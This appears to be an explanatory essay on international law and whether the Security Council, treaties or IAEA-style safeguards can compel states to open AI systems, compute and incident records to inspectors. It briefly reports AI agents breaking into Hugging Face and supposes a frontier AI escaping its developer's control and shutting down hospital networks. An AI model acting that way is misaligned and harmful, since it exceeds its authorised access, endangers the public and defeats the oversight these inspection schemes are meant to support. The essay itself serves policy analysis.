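# Can international bodies compel states to give access to AI systems, compute and incident records?

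## What an access mandate is and who can bind a state

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit reactors and enrichment plants to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons do similar work at chemical plants. Both can enter because the host states agreed by treaty to admit them. Nothing comparable exists for AI. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the agents that run on them. Other governments learn about these systems from what the companies publish, what their own regulators can obtain, and accidents.

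An access mandate is a legally binding duty on a state to let an international body examine AI systems, compute or incident records under that state's jurisdiction. This definition excludes outside testing at a company's invitation, because the company can withdraw the invitation. It also excludes demands for documents from a national regulator, which may have strong legal force but answers to one government. A UN resolution that encourages transparency doesn't qualify either, because it isn't binding.

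### What an inspector would want to see

The shallowest kind of access to a model is query access, in which an inspector gives the model questions or tasks and records its responses. A biosecurity team could use it to learn whether a model will guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but would learn much less about what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. For that, the team would want the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model. With the weights, an inspector can retrain the model to stop refusing and then test what it can do, or study its internal workings directly. Source code, the programs that train and run the model, would show other things, such as what behaviour the developer rewarded in training or whether a monitoring system the developer advertises does anything. Deeper access also increases the risk to the owner,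 because anyone who steals the weights has the product itself.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Here an inspector might ask for chip counts, site visits and usage logs, and these are worth most in combination. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A visiting inspector can count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with the declaration. The logs then show how long the chips worked together on a single job. If they ran for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their top speed, the job consumed

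100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is enough to train a very large model. If the state had described the site as a host for online shopping, it would have some explaining to do. The chip count on its own gives only a ceiling on what the site could have done, and logs on their own are only as good as the honesty of whoever kept them. Neither reveals what the finished model can do.

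An incident record consists of the logs, reports and other evidence of a serious failure or misuse of an AI system. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, such a record would have included the agents' activity logs, the commands they ran and the two companies' accounts of how they discovered the break-in. Reading such a record doesn't require a permanent presence in a laboratory, but someone has to keep it, usually the company that had the incident.

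### Why states have to agree, and the main exception

Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that such a state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. The United States and France never became parties to the Convention, but the consent rule still applies to them because governments and courts treat it as customary law that binds all states.

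If forty states concluded an AI inspection treaty and China stayed out, inspectors could enter data centres in the forty but could not lawfully demand entry to any in China. Most major treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, which means formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in its legislature. Until then, a state that has signed has only a duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

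Customary international law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty. But it forms from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and most states do not let international inspectors into AI laboratories.

The main exception to this comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Formally this is also consent, since each of the 193 members gave it on joining. But they gave it in advance, without knowing what the Council would decide, and a member cannot withdraw it because it dislikes a particular decision. The Council is therefore the only existing global body that might impose an access mandate on a state that objects.

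The UN Security Council's voting rule makes it hard to pass a binding access mandate. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others, whom the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Council has long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although the Charter's literal wording requires all five to vote in favour. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, accepted this practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. An access mandate could therefore pass with nine votes in favour while China and Russia abstained, but a vote against by any permanent member, such as the United States, would defeat it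 even if the other fourteen members voted in favour.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council may veto a measure aimed at itself under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that lets the Council impose measures on states once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes. The two countries with the most compute, the United States and China, are both permanent members.

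Not every resolution contains a decision in the sense of Article 25. In the Namibia opinion, the Court held that binding decisions need not come under Chapter VII, and that whether a resolution binds states depends on its wording, the debate that led to it, the Charter articles the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances. Drafters who want to bind states normally write "decides", while "urges" and "encourages" signal a recommendation. Lawyers would dispute whether a resolution that "calls upon" states to hand over incident records is binding. The question has not come up for AI, since the Council has held meetings on the subject but taken no decision.

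On matters like this, Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter give the General Assembly power only to discuss and recommend, even when its members are unanimous. All 193 UN members have one vote each there, and none has a veto. The Assembly's binding powers concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and each member's share of it under Article 17. Under the "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950, the Assembly can take up a threat to the peace when a veto has paralysed the Council, but it can still only make recommendations. It can also adopt the text of a treaty and invite states to join, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but under the consent rule the treaty can bind only the states that ratify it.

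### Binding the state is not binding the company

The weights of frontier AI systems are mostly held by companies, while treaties and Security Council decisions are, with few exceptions, addressed to states. If a state has accepted inspections and inspectors arrive at a privately owned data centre on its territory, they have a right against the state, but the government still needs a statute, a licence condition or a court order to make the company admit them. If it has none, the state is in breach of its obligation, while the company may have broken no law. Some obligations are self-executing, meaning that national courts apply them without further legislation, but designers of an inspection system should not count on this.

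A company with its headquarters in one country can train a model on chips it rents in another. The host country controls the building, while the home country has more control over the company's executives and files. A mandate that bound only one of these countries could leave inspectors without some of the access they need.

The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how differently states can pass on the same duty to companies. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Article 3 of its convention obliges each party to address the risks that private companies' AI creates, but lets the party choose how. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* already differ. The EU will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors through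 its own AI Act. Norway also undertakes to apply them to private actors, but doesn't name a law. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The convention would therefore reach a company in Paris through detailed EU regulation, while its effect on a company in Kyiv would depend on which measures the Ukrainian government considers appropriate.

### What exists for AI now

That convention is the closest thing to binding international law made specifically for AI, but it is not yet in force. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including three Council of Europe member states, according to BABL AI's *Council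 of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five, and at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states.

Even in force, the convention would not give international inspectors a right of entry. Each party would have to set up domestic oversight and report periodically to a conference of the parties on how it applies the convention. Article 3 excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exclusion is a large gap for inspectors interested in frontier AI systems, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

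The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Their remit excludes military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, it synthesises and analyses existing research, may consult outside experts informally, and does not set rules or enforce standards. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss the Panel's findings and compare their own approaches. It first met for substantive talks in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body either.

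The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may ask a developer for data, and the developer may decline. The Panel's own *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. A body that works from existing research is badly placed to get that evidence sooner, because some of the most useful evidence is in companies' unpublished logs and test results.

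The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organization that China proposed in 2025 and will be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as The Next Web reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No G7 or EU country was among them, as The Business Times noted in *Waico*. Eight more states joined at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One of the eight, Georgia, had already signed the Council of Europe convention, so the two groups overlap slightly.

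It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the government decree by which Russia accepted it. The date seems more likely to be that of the decree, because China had ratified only weeks earlier.

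*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, by 孙 and 周 (2026) of Xinhua, China's state news agency, is the fullest account of the WAICO agreement. They write that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. They report that WAICO will provide training and technology for developing countries, match supply with demand between members, and support the UN's role in AI governance. They also write that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. Their account mentions no inspections and no duty to hand over information. WAICO could acquire new functions later, but its members would have to agree to them, and it is recruiting members on the promise of light obligations.

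### Where the power might come from

People who want outside access to frontier AI systems disagree about who could secure it. Some hold that the Security Council can already order states to admit inspectors, as it ordered Iraq to do in 1991, once it finds that frontier AI threatens the peace. Others think only a treaty would work, because the states that matter most will open their data centres only on terms they have negotiated. Others would leave access to national and regional regulators, who have direct power over the companies. Some would begin with a duty to share incident records, because they expect states to hand over evidence of an accident long before they allow access to model weights.

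## The view that the Security Council can already order access

Supporters of this view would say that no new treaty is needed, because states accepted the Security Council's power to order access when they joined the UN. The Council has ordered Iraq and Syria to open whatever sites inspectors chose, and it has several times ordered every state to change its laws. An order to open a data centre would be a new use of those powers.

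No government or author seems to have published a proposal for such an order, so the case for one rests on precedent. People who want the Council to do more about AI tend to ask for much less. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's work, recommends an informal expert group and voluntary commitments. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposes recurring briefings on AI and more thought about when AI would justify action under Chapter VII.

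### The powers in the Charter

Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council "shall determine the existence of any threat to the peace" and then either make recommendations or decide on measures. The best-known court ruling on these powers came from the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal that the Council created for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb in its custody, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. In October 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges ruled that it did have this power. They were deciding whether their own court was lawful, which is a reason not to treat the ruling as conclusive.

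The judges gave the Council a "very wide discretion" under Article 39, because a threat to the peace is a more political idea than an act of aggression. But they held that a finding must stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter, and that the Council is not above the law. They did not say how tight that limit is and did not need to, because Yugoslavia was at war and the Council had long treated civil wars, such as those in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia, as threats to the peace. An order about AI in peacetime would be a harder case. Supporters can reply that the Council has since treated public health emergencies as security matters. They can also cite Security Council Report, which notes that the Charter's security rules depend on effects rather than on particular technologies. The Council would still have to find that frontier AI qualifies as a threat to the peace before it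 could choose measures.

Article 41 lets the Council decide on "measures not involving the use of armed force". Its examples include breaking off trade, communications and diplomatic relations, and Tadić argued that a court did not resemble them. The ICTY judges answered that the list is not exhaustive and that the article requires only that a measure not involve armed force. Tadić also argued that Article 41 covers only steps that states take, such as sanctions. The judges replied that if the UN can act through its members, it can certainly act through its own organs when it has the resources.

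Both answers support the case for AI inspections. Counting chips and copying logs involves no armed force, and Article 29 lets the Council set up subsidiary organs, so it could create its own inspectorate or give the job to an existing agency. Inspection is arguably a smaller stretch of Article 41 than the tribunal was, since the tribunal took over Germany's investigation of Tadić and had the power to imprison him.

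The state's most natural defence would be Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and regulating software companies sounds like such a matter. But the article makes an exception for "enforcement measures under Chapter VII", and the ICTY judges relied on it when Tadić pleaded state sovereignty. The case was also an easy one, because Bosnia and Germany, the two states most directly affected, had both accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction.

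The exception to Article 2(7) covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which could include freezing a company's logs while the Council decides what to do. But the ICTY judges observed that provisional measures are not enforcement, so they remain subject to Article 2(7), and that lawyers dispute whether they are binding. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, but the exception does not cover such investigations because Article 34 is in Chapter VI. A drafter would do better to order the freeze under Article 41.

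The International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) is the authority for the Security Council's power to bind states outside Chapter VII. It concerned South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia after the General Assembly had ended its mandate to govern there. In resolution 276 (1970), the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings with South Africa that implied its presence was legal. Some argued that Article 25 makes only enforcement measures binding. The judges pointed out that Articles 48 and 49 already make those measures binding, so Article 25 would have no purpose if it covered nothing else.

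The judges held the relevant paragraphs binding, including one that began "Calls upon all States", despite arguments from others that the language of the resolutions was too soft to impose duties. They had read these paragraphs together with earlier resolutions in which the Council had recalled Article 25. They added that a Council decision binds even the members that voted against it. By 11 votes to 4, they concluded that UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and refrain from supporting it.

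The Council might still pass a binding AI order on this basis if its members could not agree to mention Chapter VII. But the state could then invoke Article 2(7), which protects domestic jurisdiction, and the exception for Chapter VII enforcement measures would not apply. Namibia is a weak answer to that objection because the territory had an international status that a company's data centre in Texas or Hangzhou lacks. The safest draft would include the words "acting under Chapter VII" and use "decides" for every duty.

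Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations, including the Article 25 duty to carry out Council decisions, prevail over those under "any other international agreement". The International Court of Justice took this view provisionally in 1992, when Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. A state could therefore not use an investment treaty protecting a data centre's foreign owner as grounds for refusing an AI access order. Nor could a member of WAICO, the China-led AI organisation, rely on the light obligations in that organisation's founding agreement. Article 103 doesn't mention national constitutions, statutes or private contracts, so a government would still have to resolve any conflicts with those domestically.

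### What the Council has ordered single states to do

Iraq is the clearest precedent. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council decided in *Resolution 687* (1991) that Iraq "shall unconditionally accept" the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq had to declare the locations, amounts and types of these items within 15 days and agree to urgent on-site inspection. The order also covered research and development facilities. A new Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it designated, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear sites.

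That power to designate sites meant Iraq's own declaration did not limit the search. In September 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the Council's president stated that the commission was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection. AI inspectors would need similar authority. A company might describe a training log as a commercial document with no bearing on safety, and if its government made the final decision, the inspectors would see only what the government chose to release.

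The UN Security Council widened the duty in August 1991 with *Resolution 707*, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's weapons programmes and unrestricted access to facilities, equipment and records. *Resolution 1441* (2002), which all fifteen Council members supported, went further. It required Iraq to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to any site or record the inspectors wished to see, including underground sites. It also overrode the special procedures for visits to presidential sites that the UN and Iraq had agreed in 1998. Iraq had to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, even those it said were unrelated to weapons. Inspectors could interview officials and other people, and demand the names of everyone who had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate,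 would count as a further "material breach" of Iraq's obligations.

Opponents can object that Iraq consented. Resolution 687 set the terms of a ceasefire, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance, which came three days later. This weakens the precedent, but less than it first appears. Iraq's acceptance brought the formal ceasefire into effect, but the weapons section said that Iraq "shall" accept inspection. In resolution 1441, the Council stated that the resolution was binding on Iraq and demanded only that Iraq confirm its intention to comply.

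The Council ordered access again in September 2013, over Syria's chemical weapons. In resolution 2118, adopted unanimously, it decided that Syria would give personnel from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) "immediate and unfettered access" to all sites, and to individuals whom the OPCW considered important to its work. The Council recalled Article 25 in the preamble rather than invoking Chapter VII for these duties, as the Namibia opinion allows. It also decided that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. Consent played a part here too, since Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention about two weeks earlier.

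The precedent that most resembles an AI incident inquiry is the investigation into the February 2005 bombing in Beirut that killed Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister. The Council set up an investigative commission with the Lebanese government's agreement and gave it access to all documents, physical evidence and sites in Lebanon that the commission considered relevant. The investigators came to suspect Syrian officials. In resolution 1636, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in October 2005, the Council gave the commission the same powers in relation to Syria and decided that Syria "must cooperate with the Commission fully and unconditionally". Syria also had to detain Syrian suspects whom the commission identified, and the commission could decide where and how to interview officials.

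Syria had not invited this inquiry. The Council was responding to a single event and wanted evidence about how it had happened. An order to hand over the logs of a serious AI accident would have the same purpose, and could probably demand less, since it need not require anyone's detention. The main difference is that the Council's earlier orders concerned states that had done something or were under serious suspicion. It acted on Iraq after an invasion, and on Syria once after a chemical attack and once after an assassination in which investigators had reason to suspect Syrian officials. A government whose only fault was to host a badly run AI company could fairly argue that these precedents don't cover it, but that argument would be considerably weaker if it refused to explain an accident that had harmed its neighbours.

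### What the Council has ordered all states to do

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373. It decided that all states "shall" prevent and suppress the financing of terrorism, make it a crime and freeze terrorists' funds without delay. The order had no end date and did not concern a particular country. It imposed several of the main obligations in the UN's 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, even on states that had never joined the treaty. The Council also set up a committee to monitor implementation and called upon states to report to it within 90 days.

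Resolution 1540 (2004) followed the same model for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council decided that all states must adopt and enforce laws to stop non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons. States also had to account for and secure related materials, and control their export. The resolution is a useful precedent for AI compute because these duties extend to sensitive materials that private companies hold for ordinary commercial reasons. The Council again called upon states to report, this time within six months.

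In resolution 2396 (2017), the Council decided that states must require airlines to send advance passenger information to national authorities, and must develop the capability to collect and analyse passengers' booking records. The aim was to help governments track foreign terrorist fighters. The Council was in effect telling governments to make private companies hand over data, which an order on AI incident records would also have to do.

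None of these three resolutions puts international inspectors into a country against its will. The terrorism committee's experts visit states only with their consent, and the weapons committee waits for an invitation. Under resolution 2396, passenger data goes to national authorities, not to the UN. Resolution 2270 (2016), one of the Council's toughest inspection orders, required all states to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea, but it too left the inspections to national customs officers.

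An AI resolution that went no further than the Security Council's existing orders to all states could therefore require every government to regulate its AI companies, and ask governments for reports on how they were doing so. It would not create a mandate for international access to AI systems, compute or incident records.

### What an AI access resolution would need

Suppose a company in State A loses control of a frontier AI system, copies of it shut down hospital networks in three neighbouring countries, and A's government refuses to release the logs. Suppose also that no permanent member of the Security Council objects to a resolution. The Council could address its order to State A alone or to every state. The table gives the main clauses of each version and the resolutions that support them.

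| Clause | Order to State A | Order to all states |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the peace | The accident and A's refusal to explain it threaten the peace (1636, on one assassination) | Loss of control over frontier AI systems threatens the peace wherever it happens (1373 on terrorism, 1540 on proliferation) |
| Declaration | Within 30 days, A lists its large data centres, frontier AI systems and serious incidents (687, 1441) | Each state keeps a register of large data centres (1540) and reports on its laws (1373 and 1540, which only "call upon" states to report) |
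| Entry | Inspectors visit any site they choose, declared or not (687, 707, 1441, 2118) | No precedent |
| Incident records | A hands over logs and lets inspectors interview staff (707, 1441, 1636) | Companies send logs to a national authority (2396, by analogy); no precedent for a duty to pass them to the UN |
| Contracts | A gives access despite confidentiality agreements and licences (687, by analogy) | States apply the order despite such agreements (687, by analogy) |
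| Model weights | No direct precedent | No precedent |
| Servers abroad | No precedent for UN inspectors entering other states that host A's companies | No precedent |
| Refusal | A false declaration is a further breach (1441), and the Council will impose Chapter VII measures (2118) | The committee reports to the Council; no precedent for fixed penalties |

Drafters could take State A's entry clause almost word for word from resolution 1441, adding data centres to the list of places. The contracts clause needs more adaptation, because the wording in resolution 687 concerned weapons sales. The Council there called upon states to enforce the arms embargo on Iraq "notwithstanding the existence of any contracts, agreements, licences or any other arrangements". The legal technique is the same for a company that has promised to keep its customers' data private, although such a company is in a different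 position from an arms dealer.

Access to model weights is the largest gap in the one-state version. A supporter would argue that a duty to open "any and all" equipment and records includes weights, because they are files on a disk. This argument supports inspecting the files, but it is weaker if inspectors want to copy the weights and retrain the model for testing. Resolution 687 made Iraq yield possession of items to UNSCOM, but these were weapons and related facilities that the Council had forbidden Iraq to keep. State A's company might be legally entitled to own and sell its model. The Council has never ordered a state to make a company hand over a lawful product so that UN staff can experiment on it.

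A different difficulty arises if the company rented its chips in State B, because an order to State A would not open B's data centres. The ICTY judges wrote that Chapter VII measures are coercive towards the state at fault and oblige the other members to cooperate in carrying them out. Supporters could argue from this that the Council can order B to admit the inspectors. But the Council has usually asked third states to enforce sanctions themselves, so B could plausibly offer to send its own officials instead and pass on what they find.

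The all-states version doesn't require states to admit inspectors, and drafters might try to add a conditional duty to do so. The order would apply to every state, but a state would have to admit inspectors only where an AI system had caused serious harm across a border. This would combine the Hariri inquiry's focus on one event with the general wording of resolution 1540. It would spare the many countries with no frontier AI companies, and no state could say that the Council had singled it out. It would still be new, because every inspection order so far has named a state whose conduct the Council had already considered, while this one would commit states in advance to admit inspectors after future accidents.

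### The objection that the Council is not a world legislature

Lawyers have argued since 2001 about whether the Council may make general rules for all states. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) that the Council had begun to do so with resolution 1373, since its orders were no longer confined to disciplining a particular country. He welcomed the change, provided that the Council used the power prudently. Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) that the Charter lets the Council respond only to specific threats, and that an open-ended set of rules against terrorism in general exceeds its powers.

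The objectors have some good support in the text of the Charter. Article 39 concerns measures to "maintain or restore" peace, which suggests a response to an actual situation. Article 26 tasks the Council with planning a system to regulate armaments, but the plans are "to be submitted to the Members", which implies that the members would then decide. If the Council can't impose general arms control directly, it would be odd if it could impose general AI control. The objectors also have support in the Tadić ruling, in which the ICTY judges wrote that the UN system has no legislature in the technical sense and no body with formal power to enact laws for states.

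Another objection is that Council legislation is unfair. Unlike a treaty, it lets fifteen governments decide for 193, and five of the fifteen can veto any rule they would not want to follow. India raised concerns of this kind when the Council debated resolution 1540. Pakistan, then a Council member, said that the Council could not legislate for the world.

Supporters can reply that Article 48 lets the Council determine whether "all the Members" or only some must carry out its decisions, and doesn't confine general orders to emergencies in a single country. The ICTY judges who found no world legislature also held that the Council has a limited power to take binding decisions, and that the lack of a legislature did not prevent it from using that power. In 2006 the tribunal's appeals judges went further and described the Council as having acted "as a legislator" when it adopted the tribunal's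 statute, according to IRMCT's *Functions and powers*, a digest of rulings kept by the tribunal's successor. That description helps the supporters' case, but the statute dealt with crimes in one region, so it isn't an example of rules for the whole world.

State practice is probably the better argument. The Council adopted resolutions 1373, 1540 and 2396 unanimously, and almost every government sent the terrorism committee a first report. Courts have used this sort of acceptance to interpret the Charter before. The ICTY judges relied on it to treat civil wars as threats to the peace, and the International Court of Justice relied on it to hold that resolutions can pass when a permanent member abstains.

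Stefan Talmon took a middle position in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). He accepted that the Council can impose general and abstract duties, but described it as a "single-issue legislator", limited to maintaining peace and to measures proportionate to the threat. By that standard, a duty to preserve and share records of serious AI accidents would be much easier to defend than a permanent right to enter every AI laboratory. An expiry date after two or three years would also answer the complaint that the Council is writing permanent law.

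The Council has been careful when it legislates. In resolution 1540 it decided that nothing in the text would alter states' rights and obligations under the main weapons treaties, although Article 103 would have allowed it to override them. It also let governments choose their own national procedures and left out inspections. Pakistan voted in favour even though it had objected that the Council could not legislate for the world. It seems very unlikely that a government with the same objection would have done so if the text had also required it to open its laboratories.

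## The view that only a treaty can create the duty

People who favour a treaty doubt that inspections ordered by the Security Council could last, because the host government would rather not have the inspectors there. They want states to first negotiate and ratify the terms of access, so that inspectors arrive under rules the host government has accepted.

People who draft AI agreements tend to assume, rather than argue, that only a treaty can create the duty, and not all of them dismiss the UN Security Council. The fullest draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps to try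 before using force, but its inspections rest on obligations that states accept by joining.

### Why consent might have to come first

Part of the case is legal. The Security Council has never given international inspectors a right of entry to every state, or made a state hand over a company's lawful product for testing. States can agree to either by treaty without a precedent. If the parties want inspectors to test model weights, or to follow a company's work onto rented servers in another member state, they can write that into the treaty and ratify it without first establishing a threat to the peace.

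The practical part of the argument is stronger, because inspectors depend on many small acts of cooperation by the host government. It has to collect chip serial numbers from companies, keep the register up to date, issue visas and punish operators who lie. A hostile government can do all of this slowly and badly without turning an inspector away. Governments are also more likely to open their laboratories if their rivals do so at the same time, and an order aimed at one state doesn't require its rivals to open theirs.

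A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the states inspectors most want to visit can refuse. Supporters of the treaty view can reply that the Security Council doesn't solve this problem for AI, because the United States and China can each veto an order against themselves. Under a treaty they would agree once and stay bound until they withdrew, whereas in the Council they could veto each new resolution the inspectors needed.

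### How nuclear safeguards turn consent into a duty

The IAEA's inspections show how a general promise becomes a right to enter a particular building. In Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, each party without nuclear weapons promises to accept safeguards on terms it will negotiate with the IAEA. Inspectors have no right to enter until the state also concludes a safeguards agreement, a treaty with the IAEA that lets the agency verify the state's nuclear material.

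These agreements follow the template in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). An agreement takes effect when the state notifies the agency that it has met its constitutional requirements, and it lasts as long as the state remains in the NPT. By May 2023 the agency had concluded comprehensive agreements with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

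A "comprehensive" agreement covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, wherever it controls them. The state sets up a national accounting system and sends the agency an initial report. Inspectors check the report through ad hoc inspections, during which they may go anywhere that the report or their own visits indicate nuclear material is present. Meanwhile, the state and the agency agree on a list of "strategic points" in each plant. After that, inspectors on routine inspections may visit only those points and examine the records.

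Routine inspections are fairly limited. The agency gives a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, although it may make some visits unannounced. Each reactor adds at most a sixth of an inspector's working year to the state's annual total of inspections. The state can object to individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff. If an AI treaty copied that rule, an inspector could not test for herself whether a model would help someone make a virus. She would have to ask the company's engineers to run the test while she watched.

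The method is mainly bookkeeping, which suits chips well. Suppose a state's register starts the year at 100,000 chips, and companies then import 20,000 and scrap 5,000. The register should show 115,000. If inspectors count 114,200, then 800 are missing. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, those 800 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, but would need almost twelve years for one of 3 × 10²⁶. The treaty would have to define how large a loss matters, as nuclear safeguards do by aiming to detect the diversion of "significant quantities". This kind of bookkeeping doesn't suit model weights, because a thief can copy them without changing the inventory.

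When the state's information is not adequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, beyond the routine number of visits or the agreed locations. But under INFCIRC/153 it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can call upon it to act without delay when the matter is essential and urgent. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report the state to the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can then veto action against the state, which the treaty route was meant to avoid.

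A larger weakness was that inspectors spent their time at the places a state had declared, which allowed Iraq to run a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including uranium mines and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working, and can take environmental samples at places the state never declared.

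The Additional Protocol is a separate treaty, and states can decline it. At the end of 2024, 31 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For those states, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would likewise leave inspectors unable to rule out undeclared ones.

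### What the nuclear-weapon states agreed to open

The NPT does not require China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States to accept safeguards. In the 1960s this exemption was a serious obstacle to winning over industrial countries without nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 that the United States would not ask other countries to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to place all American nuclear activities under safeguards except those with "direct national security significance". All five states later signed what the Arms Control Association calls voluntary offer agreements.

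The name is slightly misleading, because the US agreement, once in force, does oblige the United States to accept safeguards at its civil facilities. But the US government determines which facilities are eligible, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008) explains, and it can remove a facility from the list when it sees fit. The IAEA then chooses from the facilities that remain. The US version of the Additional Protocol has a similar exclusion for locations and information associated with activities of direct national security significance, according to a US government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

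The lists can be broad. The United States and the United Kingdom both designate all their civilian nuclear facilities, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, but this doesn't give inspectors access to warhead factories. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, says the US designates its facilities to reassure other countries that safeguards won't put their plants at an economic disadvantage to American ones.

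For nuclear weapons the arrangement makes some sense, because the NPT was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb and everyone knew that five states already had it. For AI, the same arrangement would apply the weakest inspection rules to the leading states, whose systems matter most. Inspectors would have full rights in a Brazilian data centre that hosts customer-service chatbots, while the United States and China could choose which of the world's most capable systems to show them.

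The national security exclusion would also be harder to limit. A nuclear power station and a warhead factory are usually in different buildings, but a single frontier AI system can both write advertisements for a shop and look for weaknesses in an enemy's power grid. A government could therefore plausibly claim that every leading developer has direct national security significance.

### A current bargain over access

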